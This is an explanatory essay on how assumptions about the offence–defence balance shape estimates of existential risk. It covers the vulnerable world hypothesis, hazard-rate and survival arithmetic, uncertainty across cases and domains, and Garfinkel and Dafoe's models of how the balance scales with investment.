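# Offence, defence and the odds of human survival: how assumptions about the balance change existential risk estimates

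## What does it mean for technology to favour attack or defence, and why does survival depend on it?

The offence–defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent that attack. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars between states. It has since been borrowed by people who study existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. They use it because any estimate of whether humanity survives its own inventions depends heavily on whether those inventions favour attackers or defenders.

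One laboratory could release an engineered pathogen in an afternoon, and the pathogen would then multiply without further effort from anyone. A vaccine would have to be designed, tested, manufactured and delivered to billions of people while the infection spread. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on AI and national security, argues that this difference in speed gives attackers the advantage in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about biosecurity today, though it relies on one study.

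### A ratio of costs

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked why states that would all prefer peace still arm against each other. His answer began from the security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer tends to make its neighbours less safe. The dilemma is worst when offence has the advantage, which for Jervis meant that destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. He separated this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow, which affects how dangerous a crisis becomes.

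Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. Suppose a country spends $1 billion guarding its border and its neighbour would need to spend $3 billion to break through. The balance is 3:1, which favours defence. If the neighbour needed to spend only $500 million, the balance would be 1:2, which favours offence.

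A country's offence-defence balance depends on what the attacker wants. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a mountainous country that has a 3:1 advantage against an invader who wants half its land, but only 1:1 against one who wants all of it, because its small population cannot cover the whole territory. Two rivals also have a separate balance for each direction of attack. If the balance is 3:1 when A attacks B and 1:6 when B attacks A, multiplying the two gives a compound balance of 1:2, which favours offence even though B has the advantage when A attacks. The essay concludes that both countries would lean towards attacking, but the arithmetic implies only that at least one of them would need fewer resources to attack than to defend itself.

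Writers also use the term for things other than cost. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several, including the stability of relations between states, the extent of the damage and the power to coerce. Cost is the most useful of these meanings for questions of survival because it directly affects who can afford to attack and whether anyone can afford to stop them. "Offence-dominant" is shorthand for a technology that gives some kind of attacker, with some aim, a lasting advantage over defence rather than a head start of a few years.

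### When the stake is survival

Jervis was writing about armies and land. A state that loses a province may win it back, and even a crushing defeat usually leaves survivors who can rebuild. Humanity cannot recover from extinction, so defences against it have to be better than defences against invasion.

If a defence stops 99 per cent of attacks, and 100 independent attempts are made that would each end civilisation if they succeeded, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Raising the defence to 99.9 per cent raises that chance to about 90 per cent. The defence has to be nearly perfect everywhere because an attacker needs to succeed only once. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes this point about power grids and similar systems, where operators sometimes leave software unpatched for years or decades. Real attempts are rarely independent, because both attackers and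 defenders learn from failed attacks.

The same arithmetic applies to time. A hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a particular year or century, given that none has happened yet. A steady hazard rate of 1 per cent a year leaves about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century, and 0.1 per cent leaves about 90 per cent. The rate can also change. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a burst of AI-driven invention would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, although some of the inventions would help protect against it.

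Deterrence between states can make up for a lack of defence. Jervis thought it impossible to defend against nuclear weapons, but he judged the result equivalent to a world where defence has the advantage, because whoever attacks will be destroyed in turn. This deters only attackers who want to live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too. He argues that deterrence would not be enough to stop them even if the police were certain to catch every culprit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that where mutual assured destruction does not apply, somebody has to build a working defence against each offensive technology, and is pessimistic that this can succeed in every domain that matters.

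The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to treating the residual as a fixed group. He thinks totalitarian regimes and ideologies drive a significant fraction of its members into it, so resisting totalitarianism would shrink it. Bostrom's estimate suggests that this would reduce the risk only modestly. Nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a given technology, and the answer could be anywhere from one to thousands. Suppose each order of magnitude in that range is about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people lowers that number by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the range spans three to six orders, this removes 5 to 10 per cent of the risk, which matches Bostrom's figures.

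### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In his wider argument, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no technology can be uninvented. His main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. No one knew this before doing the physics, and Bostrom attributes the outcome to luck.

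The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point reach capabilities that make its own devastation "extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
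- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, above all where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom sets the threshold for "devastation" below existential catastrophe, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Humanity could therefore have good odds of long-term survival even in a world that is vulnerable in his sense. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but does not focus on it. The hypothesis also does not imply doom, since civilisation might leave the default condition, and he discusses far stronger policing and global governance as ways of doing so. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*,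 an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, cites an earlier version of the worry in a speech Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and only Type 1 is a plain case of attack being easier than defence. It exists when destruction becomes so easy that the few people willing to cause it (the "apocalyptic residual") are enough to devastate civilisation. The easier an attack is, the less damage each one needs to do for the world to count as vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year, most cities would probably escape, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same effort could produce a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would fall within a few years, because one willing group anywhere would be enough.

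A Type 2a vulnerability gives powerful actors strong reasons to cause destruction, without making destruction any easier. If Cold War technology had made missile submarines easy to track, neither superpower could have been sure it could retaliate, and fear of the other side's first strike could have started a war. This is Jervis's question about timing, applied to a war that could destroy civilisation. Defensive technology can make the danger worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a state with truly effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation.

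The remaining two types involve no attacker. Type 2b covers harm that builds up from the ordinary choices of many people. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. He guesses that a private saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half the world's population into a habit that ruins civilisation. Type 0 covers accidents. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Manhattan Project scientists had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom's point is that the mistake could have been in this earlier calculation instead.

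So a world can be vulnerable without any offence-dominant technology, and having one does not necessarily make it vulnerable, because the number of actors who hold a weapon and what they want matter as much as the cost ratio. Nuclear missiles, for example, outmatch existing defences, but only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote, and deterrence has so far restrained them.

Ćirković criticises the urn for treating invention as a blind draw, when new technologies grow out of neighbouring ones and researchers could map where the dangerous ones lie. He compares this to a good mechanic, who can tell which parts of a car are likely to fail without knowing every part. Bostrom concedes some of this, and suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. But a map might miss some dangers. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023)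 describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread sands of magnesium, each grain thinly coated in oxide. Fire would be almost unknown there and would seem implausible. Once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a blaze that consumed everything in its path. The research needed to map this danger would also reveal how to start the blaze.

### Supposing one case or the other

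Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen thinks disagreement over it underlies many disputes about extinction risk. His optimistic alternative, the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He deliberately leaves a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses, so their probabilities need not add up to one. He also notes that danger depends on contingent facts as well as on physics. For instance, whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends on what existing immune systems can recognise.

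People who argue about survival under this uncertainty usually condition, meaning they work out probabilities by supposing that some statement is true. They do this for different purposes, and they make mistakes when they confuse these purposes. The difference is easier to see in an invented example, in which a government is considering a network of vaccine factories. For simplicity, it assumes there are only two possibilities, and it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that biology is offence-dominant and a 20 per cent chance that it is defence-dominant.

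One way to estimate a probability is to work it out separately under different assumptions. The government's analysts find that humanity has a 30 per cent chance of surviving the century if biology is offence-dominant, and an 80 per cent chance if it is defence-dominant. Both figures are conditional, so a forecast has to weight each one by the probability that its assumption is true.

Conditioning on an observation is also a way to learn from evidence. Suppose a dangerous pathogen escapes and vaccine-makers contain it in time. The analysts had given this outcome a 25 per cent chance if biology is offence-dominant and a 75 per cent chance if it is defence-dominant. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of the two cases, 80 and 20 per cent, gives 0.20 and 0.15, which add up to 0.35. The government's estimate of the chance that biology is offence-dominant therefore falls from 80 per cent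 to 0.20 divided by 0.35, or about 57 per cent.

Choosing a policy depends on how much it would help in each case, as well as how likely each case is. Suppose that, before any such outbreak, the analysts estimate that the factories would raise the chance of survival by 1 percentage point if biology is offence-dominant and by 10 points if it is defence-dominant. These effects are the policy's leverage in each case. At the original odds, the expected gain is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 points, and 2 of those points come from the case the government thinks four times less likely. It may well make sense to design the factories as though biology were defence-dominant while still believing that it probably isn't. But planners who had worked on that assumption for years would be wrong to start quoting 80 per cent as humanity's chance of survival. If the factories make defence cheaper, the defence-dominant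 case becomes more likely, but the decision to plan for that case is no evidence for it.

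## How much does the estimated chance of survival change when one case is assumed?

Suppose the yearly hazard rate is 1 per cent if offence has the lasting advantage, and 0.01 per cent if defence has it. Humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years is then about 0.004 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second. The hazard rates are invented, but a simple model of attackers shows how such numbers could arise.

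### From attackers to lifetimes

John Sotos's model of how long a technological civilisation lasts has two inputs. E is the number of actors able to end civilisation, and P is the probability that each one does so in a given year. The probability that a single actor does not end civilisation in a given year is therefore 1 − P. If the actors behave independently, civilisation survives one year with probability (1 − P)^E and y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey).

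The median lifetime is the value of y at which this probability falls to one half. Taking logarithms gives y = ln 0.5 / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so the median is about 0.7/(EP). The average lifetime is somewhat longer, just under 1/(EP). For practical purposes only the product of E and P matters, so multiplying the number of capable people by ten shortens civilisation's life as much as making each of them ten times more likely to attack.

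Sotos focused on biotechnology and used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate how many people might have the necessary skills. Even with optimistic assumptions about P, the model gave human civilisation a median lifetime of decades to centuries. A median of 50 years implies an EP of about 1.4 per cent a year, and a median of 500 years implies about 0.14 per cent.

The mathematician Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had already made a starker argument of the same kind. He wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations when Earth is presumably not special. He argues that any species able to build rockets also has the computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry and will do so almost immediately, after which some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. In Sotos's terms, Cooper assumes that EP becomes large in every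 civilisation soon after that civilisation reaches space.

Both arguments hold even if no one is especially likely to attack. If 100,000 people are capable of ending civilisation, and each has about a one in 14 million chance of doing so per year, civilisation's median lifetime is only 100 years. Nobody can measure a probability that small by studying people, so estimates of P rest largely on judgement. The number of capable people is easier to investigate.

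Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a central estimate of 89,000 individuals who could engineer a virus capable of causing an epidemic, with a 90 per cent range from 23,000 to 405,000. The central estimate would rise to 981,000 if AI systems could help produce workable attack plans and coach people in the laboratory well enough that an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic would then rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records gave lower median figures, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

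These yearly risks are close to those implied by Sotos's lifetimes, but they are for a much smaller disaster. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic that takes off is 2.5 million deaths, and the top of the 90 per cent range is 10 million. If one such epidemic in a thousand ended civilisation, a yearly epidemic risk of 1 per cent would mean a median lifetime of about 69,000 years. Righetti leaves out attacks by states, and finds that expected deaths would be several times higher if AI also helped attackers discover new viruses. Even so, the comparison suggests that Sotos's short lifetimes depend on equating the ability to make a dangerous pathogen with the ability to end civilisation.

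Righetti's figures also show that E and P can move in opposite directions. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because nearly all the people who gain the ability lack a doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti judges them less likely to try than those who have one. Multiplying a growing E by an unchanged P would overstate the risk.

The offence–defence balance mainly affects E in the model. A person who can make a lethal virus can end civilisation only if vaccines, protective equipment and quarantine would fail to stop it. Better defences therefore reduce the number of people counted in E without changing anyone's skills or intentions. Policing and deterrence mostly affect P, by making capable people less likely to try or to get as far as releasing a virus.

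Suppose that 100,000 people could defeat today's defences, and that each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in any year. The hazard rate is 1 per cent a year and the median lifetime is about 69 years. Now suppose that better defences stop all but the 1,000 most capable, who are no more inclined to attack than the rest. The hazard rate falls to 0.01 per cent a year and the median lifetime rises to about 6,900 years.

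In this model, stopping nine attackers in ten only lengthens the median survival time from 69 years to 690. That gain disappears if the number of people capable of attacking then grows tenfold.

### Combining the two cases

Most forecasters are not certain which case holds. Suppose one of them thinks the hazard rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent a year, and wants to estimate the chance that humanity survives for 1,000 years.

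The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 per cent, in the offence-dominant case and 0.9999^1,000, or about 90 per cent, in the defence-dominant case. Weighting each case by one half gives a mixed estimate of about 45 per cent. Averaging the hazard rates first, to get 0.505 per cent a year, would wrongly give 0.99495^1,000, or about 0.6 per cent, which is roughly one-seventieth of the correct estimate.

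The shortcut fails because it uses a single hazard rate of 0.505 per cent, to which the forecaster has given no probability. The forecaster has split the probability evenly between a safe world and a dangerous one.

| Years | Offence-dominant (1% a year) | Defence-dominant (0.01% a year) | Mixed estimate | Hazard rates averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 68% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 45% | 0.6% |
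| 10,000 | practically zero | 37% | 18% | practically zero |

Over a century the two methods differ by only 8 percentage points, so the shortcut causes little error in short forecasts. Over longer periods, nearly all of the mixed estimate comes from the defence-dominant case. The offence-dominant case contributes about 18 of the 68 percentage points at 100 years, but only 0.002 of the 45 at 1,000 years.

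Doubling the hazard rate in the offence-dominant case, from 1 to 2 per cent, has no visible effect on the thousand-year estimate, but lowering the probability of the defence-dominant case from 50 to 10 per cent cuts the estimate from 45 to 9 per cent. The estimate also depends on the hazard rate within the defence-dominant case. At even odds, raising that rate from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent lowers the estimate from 45 to 18 per cent. Forecasters interested in the long run should therefore spend more effort on how likely defence is to dominate, and how low the hazard rate would then be, than on the exact hazard rate if offence dominates.

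A forecaster who assumes either case will misjudge the chance of survival over 1,000 years by about 45 percentage points. In relative terms, assuming defence-dominance doubles the mixed estimate, while assuming offence-dominance divides it by about 10,000. This relative difference matters when somebody multiplies the chance of survival by the value of a very long future.

The average lifetime shows the same effect. It is about 100 years at a hazard rate of 1 per cent and 10,000 years at 0.01 per cent. If the two rates are equally likely, the expected lifetime is 5,050 years, whereas using their average, 0.505 per cent, would give 198 years.

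*The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes a single constant rate of catastrophe and concludes that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years. Several readers objected to using a single rate. One argued that civilisation has a more than 50 per cent chance of becoming so robust that the risk is tiny, and that this chance makes its expected lifetime enormous whatever happens otherwise.

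Another reader compared a danger that probably doesn't exist with a smaller one that certainly does. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a danger exists, with a yearly hazard rate of 1 per cent if it does. The chance of surviving it never falls below 99 per cent, however long the period. A danger that certainly exists and has a yearly hazard rate of 0.01 per cent poses the same risk in the first year, but the chance of surviving it falls to 37 per cent after 10,000 years and almost zero after 100,000.

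The essay's justification is that the long-run hazard rate cannot get very low, because old threats linger, new ones keep arriving, and the barriers to using them keep falling. If that is right, even the safest plausible world is not very safe, and mixing cases will not produce a vast expected future. But the claim would have to be almost certainly right, because in the example above, even a 1 per cent chance of the defence-dominant case gives a higher estimated chance of surviving a thousand years (0.9 per cent) than averaging the hazard rates at even odds.

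### Uncertain hazard rates

Two cases are enough to show the effect, but real uncertainty covers a range of hazard rates. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) works out what happens when the rate is constant but unknown. The Lindy effect is a statistical pattern in which things that have lasted longer tend to have longer remaining lifetimes, as with books that have stayed in print for centuries.

If the hazard rate k is known, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−kt). If k is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum K, averaging over its possible values gives (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which soon becomes almost exactly 1/(Kt) as t grows. With a maximum of 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 10 per cent, but fixing the rate at its average of 0.5 per cent lowers it to 0.7 per cent. Under a fixed rate, each further millennium multiplies the chance of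 survival by the same small fraction, whereas under Ord's averaged curve, making the period ten times longer makes survival only ten times less likely.

The curve flattens because each year survived is evidence against the higher rates. In the two-case example, the forecaster's effective hazard rate starts at 0.505 per cent. A forecaster who finds humanity still alive a century later should think the offence-dominant case only 27 per cent likely, which brings the effective rate down to 0.28 per cent. After 500 years it would be 0.017 per cent, not far above the lowest rate the forecaster thinks possible. Nothing about the world has become safer in the meantime. As Ord stresses, the change is in the observer. (Whether humanity's actual past can count as evidence in this way is a harder problem, because only survivors are around to look at it.)

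The economist Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, had found the same mathematics in a different problem. Economists reduce the value of future benefits by a yearly discount rate, and over centuries a small difference in the rate greatly changes the result. Weitzman showed that someone unsure of the rate should average the discount factors (what a dollar at each future date is worth today), not the rates themselves. The effective rate then falls towards the lowest possible one. He also showed that when each possible rate is constant, the speed of this fall equals the variance of the rates, with each rate weighted by its probability and its discount factor. The effective rate therefore falls quickly when the possible rates are far apart, and stops falling once only one of them still has significant weight.

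Economists have argued over Weitzman's result. According to a passage that one reader quoted in reply to *The discount rate is not zero*, Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that judging projects by their expected value at a future date, rather than today, makes the effective rate rise instead of fall. Most participants in the debate, according to the same passage, have come to accept something like Weitzman's conclusion. The puzzle doesn't carry over to survival, because averaging survival probabilities follows from the rules of probability, whereas averaging discount factors is a choice about how to value a project.

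*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* applies the idea to forecasts of nuclear war. Experts estimate the chance of war in the next year, and commentators extend the figure to a century as though each year were a toss of the same coin. At 5 per cent a year, a deliberately high figure, the chance of avoiding war for 100 years is 0.6 per cent. It rises to 17 per cent in a model that starts at 5 per cent but lowers its estimate after each peaceful year. With more realistic inputs, the same adjustment reduces the chance of war within a century from 76 to 57 per cent.

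A formula from research on how people and animals value delayed rewards gives almost the same answer as the essay's high-risk example. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes the formula and credits it to the biologist Peter Sozou. An animal that stores food may not know how often thieves raid the store, so it should weight each possible rate of theft by its probability. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the chance that the food is still there after time t is 1/(1 + mt). With a mean of 5 per cent a year, the chance after 100 years is one in six, or about 17 per cent.

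Ord's slow decline in the chance of survival continues indefinitely only if the forecaster allows for hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero. If the forecaster is certain that the rate is above some floor, the chance of survival eventually falls exponentially at the floor rate, as it does in the two-case example after the first few centuries. Ord also warns that averages of very long lifetimes can depend almost entirely on durations far beyond anything in the data. Estimates of civilisation's expected lifetime are therefore much less reliable than estimates of its chance of surviving the next few centuries.

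Hazard rates can also rise. Ord finds that the slow decline still holds if the hazard grows as a power of time, such as its square, but not if it grows exponentially. Suppose the defence-dominant case starts at 0.01 per cent a year, but the number of capable attackers doubles every 20 years while everything else stays the same. The chance of survival is still 91 per cent over 100 years, but it falls to 5 per cent over 200 years and practically zero over 300. Defence would look dominant for several generations before losing its advantage.

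*Survivorship curves and existential risk* distinguishes state risks, which continue for as long as humanity is exposed to them, from transition risks, which humanity faces once. A transition risk lowers the chance of survival by a fixed fraction, so it does not behave like a yearly rate. One reader of the nuclear war essay made this point about Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, most of which comes from AI. The chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 16 per cent if the same risk recurred every century, but 83 per cent if all of it came from a single transition and no other risk followed.

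The assumed shape of the hazard can affect a risk estimate more than the data does. Sepulveda-Jimenez compared three structures for the risk that civilisation collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years, and fitted each to forecasts from the same tournament. The estimates ranged from about 1 to about 49 per cent, and nearly all of that spread came from the choice of structure.

### Dangerous people and dangerous worlds

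Sotos's formula gives every actor the same P, which is unrealistic. Sotos remarks that allowing actors to differ makes survival less likely. This is consistent with the previous results, where spreading out the hazard rates made survival more likely, because the two kinds of spread are different. An example with 100 actors shows why.

If each of 100 actors independently has a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation this year, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If two actors instead have a 50 per cent chance each and the other 98 are harmless, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of survival falls to 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. If one actor is certain to end civilisation and the other 99 are harmless, the average is again 1 per cent, but the chance of survival is zero.

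Next, suppose that the actors are all alike but nobody knows how dangerous they are. There is an even chance that all 100 are harmless or that each has a 2 per cent probability of ending civilisation. The average probability per actor is again 1 per cent. Survival is certain in the first case and has a probability of 0.98^100, or 13 per cent, in the second. Averaging the two cases gives a 57 per cent chance of survival.

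When actors differ, they all exist at the same time, so humanity has to survive every one of them. The calculation therefore multiplies the probabilities of surviving each actor, and the harmless ones don't offset the dangerous ones. When the uncertainty is about a value of P that all actors share, only one of the possible worlds is real, and it may be the safe one, so the calculation averages the probability of survival across those worlds.

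The effects also differ in size. Differences among actors matter only when some individuals are very likely to succeed. Each person in Righetti's most dangerous group, biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, has about a 0.3 in a million chance per year of trying to make a virus. With probabilities that small, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on the total across all actors, rather than on how it is divided among them. Uncertainty about the total can still have a large effect, because two analysts could easily disagree about EP by a factor of 100, which is the gap between the cases in the table.

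Bates similarly argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that a model of AI risk that treats uncertainty properly gives low-risk worlds a higher probability than earlier estimates suggested. The example of the 100 actors shows that this effect depends on uncertainty about something the dangers have in common. Uncertainty about many separate dangers, all of which humanity must survive, gives a forecaster much less reason for optimism.

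### Several domains at once

Humanity faces several separate dangers. Suppose that long-run survival requires defence to win in five domains: engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on computer networks, AI systems, and some technology not yet invented. An analyst estimates that defence has an 80 per cent chance of winning in each domain, and might naturally report that the world is probably defence-dominant.

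If the five outcomes are independent, the chance that defence wins in all five domains is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent. If they are perfectly correlated, so that defence either wins everywhere or loses everywhere, the chance is 80 per cent. We can't tell from the figures for the individual domains which is closer to the truth. The chance could even be zero, if defence always lost in exactly one domain and the only uncertainty was which one.

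Partial correlation gives an estimate in between. Suppose governments have an even chance of becoming good at cooperating. If they do, defence has a 95 per cent chance of winning in each domain, and if they don't, it has a 65 per cent chance. Each domain still has an 80 per cent chance overall. The chance of winning all five is 77 per cent with cooperation and 12 per cent without it, which averages to 44 per cent. The shared cause raises the estimate above 33 per cent for the same reason that uncertainty about a shared P did.

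There are reasons to expect some correlation. The reader who thought civilisation more than 50 per cent likely to become robust listed a different protection for nearly every threat, including cheap detection and sterilisation against pathogens and local production against broken supply chains. But that reader also listed AI that reliably does what its makers intend, and expected it to help against many dangers. Such an advance would link the domains and push the estimate towards 80 per cent. Other facts have little to do with each other. For example, whether a vaccine can outpace a virus depends on biology, which has almost no bearing on whether missile defence can work.

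The chance that defence wins everywhere also depends on the number of domains. If outcomes are independent, defence would need about an 87 per cent chance in each of five domains to have even odds of winning them all. With ten domains, it would need about 93 per cent in each. Splitting one domain into two that rise and fall together does not change the overall chance, but adding a new technology with its own physics and attackers lowers it.

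This example applies the earlier hazard rates to each of the five domains. Each domain has an 80 per cent chance of a 0.01 per cent yearly hazard rate and a 20 per cent chance of a 1 per cent rate. If humanity faced the risk from only one domain, it would have a 72 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years. With all five, the chance is about 20 per cent if the domains are independent and about 49 per cent if they are perfectly correlated.

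Referring to a single offence–defence balance hides this difference. For survival, a world counts as defence-dominant only if defence wins in every domain where a successful attack could be fatal, so averaging across domains gives the wrong answer. Suppose there are five such domains, four with a hazard rate of 0.01 per cent a year and one with a rate of 1 per cent. Defence has the advantage in most domains, yet the total hazard is about 1.04 per cent a year. Eliminating the risk in all four safer domains would raise the chance of surviving a century from about 35 to 37 per cent, while reducing the fifth domain's rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to about 95 per cent.

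## Can defence keep up as both sides become richer and more capable?

Estimates that assume either offence or defence has the advantage usually treat that advantage as fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens to it when both sides invest more. An invader can go round a wall that covers half a country's border but has to break through one that covers all of it, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France's defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

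### Attack gains first, then defence

A contest success function gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments. If A is the attacker's investment and D the defender's, expected success is F(A, D). Success might mean territory captured, missiles on target or simply victory, and investment might mean money, troops or hours of work. For a chosen level of success S*, Garfinkel and Dafoe define the offence–defence balance as

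D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

This is the defender's investment divided by the least the attacker can invest and still expect to do that well. It is the inverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio, so a higher number favours offence. It also makes explicit that the ratio can change as the defender spends more. A companion measure is how well the attacker does when the two investments stay in a fixed proportion, such as one to one.

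Garfinkel and Dafoe first apply this to a ground invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly along the front, while the attacker masses its troops at a few points. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker must outnumber them locally to break through (3:1 by an old rule of thumb, 2:1 in the paper's illustration). There is also a limit to how many troops can be useful in one place.

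Suppose the front has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops per side. If each army has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 of a unit there and gets 0.8 through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 units get through. With four, 0.8 gets through again. With five, none get through, because the defender now has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot fit enough troops at any of them to overwhelm it.

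Their other model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Both sides search at random among N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the defender will on average have missed a fraction (N − D)/N of the attacker's flaws. The attacker can therefore expect A × (N − D)/N zero days, as long as neither side has found every flaw. The results for ten flaws are as follows.

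| Defender's effort | Zero days if the attacker makes the same effort | Effort the attacker needs to expect one zero day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | impossible |

This balance looks roughly even when the defender makes one unit of effort. At five units the attacker needs less than half the defender's effort, but at ten no amount of attacker effort is enough. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, so searching for flaws does little to protect anyone. In the model, this is true when effort is low but stops being true as the defender approaches a complete search.

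The expected number of zero days can make a nearly complete defence look better than it is. If each side finds exactly nine of the ten flaws, there is a 90 per cent chance that the attacker has found the one the defender missed. If one successful attack could end civilisation, going from five units to nine would help very little, and almost all the benefit would come from finding the last flaw.

### Attacks that more spending does not stop

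Invasions and software have four properties in common, which together are enough to make growing investment favour offence at first and defence later:

- A defender who fully covers a point of attack reduces the attacker's success there to about zero.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point where the defender is weak.
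- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at one point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

Missile defence probably lacks the second property. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. Four per cent of the missiles get through, so if both sides multiply their arsenals by ten, and the attacker fires 1,000 missiles instead of 100, the expected number of hits rises from 4 to 40. To keep that number below one, the defender needs three interceptors per missile against 100 missiles and five against 1,000, or 300 interceptors in the first case and 5,000 in the second. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and fight several attackers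 in turn, but this is far from certain.

An attack may also work against a fully covered target. If one attempt in twenty succeeds even against the best possible protection, spending cannot reduce the attacker's chance below that, and repeated attempts will probably succeed eventually. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result is no reason to assume that richer societies will become safe from engineered pandemics.

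Even for software, defenders may never reach the favourable end of the table. The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) points out that defenders must still fix each flaw without breaking a running system, while attackers adapt in real time. There is a good deal of data from 2026 on whether defenders can repair flaws as fast as AI tools now find them.

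The number of flaws can grow too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations with outdated defences, cites Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones, but may also help them design safer software. If the number of flaws rises from 10 to 20 while each side's effort rises from 5 to 10, the defender still finds only half of the flaws, and the attacker expects 5 zero days instead of 2.5.

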